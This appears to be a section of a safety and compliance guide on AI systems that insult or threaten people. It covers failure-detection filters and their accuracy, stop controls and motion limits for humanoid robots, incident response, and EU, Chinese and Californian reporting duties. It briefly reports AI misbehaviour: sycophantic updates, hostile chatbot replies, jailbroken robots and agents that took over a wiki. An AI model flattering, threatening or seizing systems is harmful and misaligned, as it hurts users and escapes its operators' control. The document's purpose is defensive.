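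The filter in this example is better than the ones researchers have measured on related tasks. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, such as deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. With one general question per benchmark, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter that catches 99% of hostile replies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would need an AUROC of at least 0.989. The comparison is only a rough guide, because none of the ten failures was hostility as such and insults may be easier to spot than deception. On a set of replies to forbidden requests, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the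 benchmark's own scorer did.

Jev was better at ranking cases than at estimating how common failures were. Its average probability differed from the actual failure rate in each benchmark, so a threshold that suited one benchmark did not suit another. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with ten labelled examples. If one reply in a million is hostile, ten examples from live traffic would almost certainly all be harmless. A developer would have to collect hostile examples elsewhere, and the threshold would then reflect a much higher rate than the real one.

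Filters also need the right context, because many failures depend on something outside the reply, such as a secret that the model was supposed to keep. When the researchers gave Jev the list of secrets in one privacy benchmark, its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.95. Hostility also depends on context. A filter that checks only the reply cannot distinguish "you bald fool" as a fair response to a professor who asked for a roast from the same words as an insult to a customer who asked for a refund.

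### Stopping a robot

An output filter cannot stop a robot's arm. After staff in Cupertino struggled to hold back a dancing robot, Boran argued in *The robot didn’t go rogue* that a stop control should be obvious, immediate and practised by staff. A button in a phone app does not meet this standard if the phone is in somebody's pocket. A physical button is best placed where staff can reach it without putting a hand in the path of the arms, and a second button on a wall or a belt would help when the robot is hard to approach.

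A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely than one on wheels because it has to keep its balance. If someone cuts its power, it may fall over, possibly onto a child. The stop control therefore has to lower the robot slowly into a safe position, such as a crouch, before the motors switch off.

Limits on distance and force should make the button less necessary. Suppose a robot's arms reach 0.7 metres, it needs half a second to detect a person and stop, and a guest walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The guest covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. Adding the arms' reach gives 1.5 metres, so the robot should stop dancing when anyone comes within that distance. A restaurant with narrower aisles shouldn't run the dance there. Force depends partly on speed, and halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Such limits protect people from blows, but a gentle push can still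 knock over hot soup and burn someone.

Boran contrasts the dancing robot with BellaBot, a wheeled robot with a cat's face that carries plates in a Dublin restaurant and has no arms to swing. For many businesses, the simplest safety measure is to buy a robot that can't cause the harm they fear.

If a language model plans the robot's actions, the layer that controls the motors should not accept free-text commands. The model can choose from a fixed list of commands, such as "go to table four", while separate software with its own sensors checks every movement against limits on speed, force and distance. No customer input or model output should be able to change those limits. A jailbroken robot might still threaten a guest, but it could not swing an arm at them. These checks can't catch harm done through ordinary movements, such as putting away a walking stick that somebody needs.

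Safety standards have not kept up with humanoid robots. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014 and covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people or transport them. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots generally. A separate ISO project, 25785-1, deals with industrial robots that must actively balance, so it would not automatically apply in a restaurant. In China, the industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoid robots in 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the framework as a response to questions of physical safety and responsibility that arise when AI moves from screens into physical machines. Buyers should ask which standard the manufacturer tested a particular robot against, and whether the test included routines such as dancing.

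### After a hostile statement

The company's first job is to stop the harm, preferably by suspending only the part that caused it. If the company suspects a new prompt, it can restore the old one. If it doesn't know the cause, it may have to turn off public replies altogether, as xAI did with Grok.

Staff should save the evidence before they repair anything. This includes the full context, the model version, the settings, the retrieved pages and, for a robot, the command log and sensor readings. A company that deletes the hostile replies and replaces the model may protect its users but make the cause impossible to establish. It can instead hide the replies from the public and keep private copies.

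The operator should then notify the target of a threat directly. It also needs to tell the model's developer, because other operators may be using the same model. A robot supplier should warn its other customers about a dangerous routine. Some cases must also be reported to an authority.

Engineers should test a repair by replaying the requests that led to the hostile statement, with enough repeats and variations that a run of civil replies is unlikely to be luck. They should also test ordinary requests, in case the repaired chatbot now refuses to discuss anything unpleasant.

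Companies often say too little in public. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post about the sycophantic update "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. A useful explanation would contain:

- what the system did, with exact times and the number of people affected
- which model, prompt and settings were in use
- the cause, the tests that support it and the other causes that those tests ruled out
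- what the company still doesn't know
- what it changed, and how it tested the change

OpenAI's second post does well on most of these points. It gives the dates, describes the failed checks and presents its explanation of the cause as preliminary. It does not give the rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was. xAI's account of Grok's posts covers only part of the list, and Tencent's statements about Yuanbao cover almost none of it.

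### Which legal duties apply

A company that runs an ordinary customer-service chatbot has few specific duties when it insults someone. The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Rule | Start date | Ordinary service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, December 2027 at the earliest in practice | Outside |
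| EU AI Act, serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Outside, but its model's developer may be covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reports of hacked products | 11 September 2026 | Usually outside if it is only a website |
| China's measures on human-like services | 15 July 2026 | Outside |
| California's companion-chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Outside |

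The transparency duty is the most likely to affect a shop. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that providers must design chatbots to inform users that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that claimed to be a real person, as a customer said Woolworths' Olive did, would probably break this rule in Europe. Providers of systems that were already on the market have a later deadline, 2 December 2026, for a related duty to mark AI-generated content, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

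Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after learning of it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as 2 August 2026, but the duty will in effect apply to no one until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. In July the European Union postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

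Most service chatbots will remain outside it even then. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act's listed uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit. Customer service is not among them. An AI that interviews job candidates, like the one that seemed to lose its temper in the TikTok clip, would probably be covered. The harm must also be serious. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. Gemini's "please die" message would have met this definition only if the student had come to serious harm.

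Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He works for a compliance consultancy and is not a neutral authority, but he notes that signatories of the code of practice, including OpenAI, recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier to report a doubtful case. Under the code, signatories also consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, and the code suggests monitoring public forums and social media for signs of trouble. This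 monitoring would turn up many hostile replies that no law requires companies to report.

The July regulation moved machinery, including robots, out of the main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI functions intended only for assistance or convenience. The language model that chats with diners would therefore normally not count as a safety component, but an AI system that keeps the robot's arms away from them would.

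The relevant law for hacked devices is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product, or of a severe incident affecting its security. Most of its other requirements start in December 2027. If an attacker exploited a weakness in a robot vacuum to make it shout slurs, the manufacturer would clearly have to report it. If the attacker had guessed the owner's password instead, which would fit Ecovacs' explanation, the manufacturer might argue that the product had no weakness to report.

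Rules in China and California have concentrated on chatbots that people form relationships with. The Chinese measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and expressly exclude customer service and work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* summarises Article 13 as requiring providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them. Yuanbao's insults came in reply to requests for computer code and a greeting image, so the measures would probably not cover them even if they happened today.

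California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. It excludes bots used only for customer service. Grok's animated companions, including the foul-mouthed panda, are much closer to what legislators had in mind. A shop whose chatbot threatens a customer may still face a claim under ordinary consumer or injury law, but none of the incident-reporting rules in the table requires the shop to report what went wrong.
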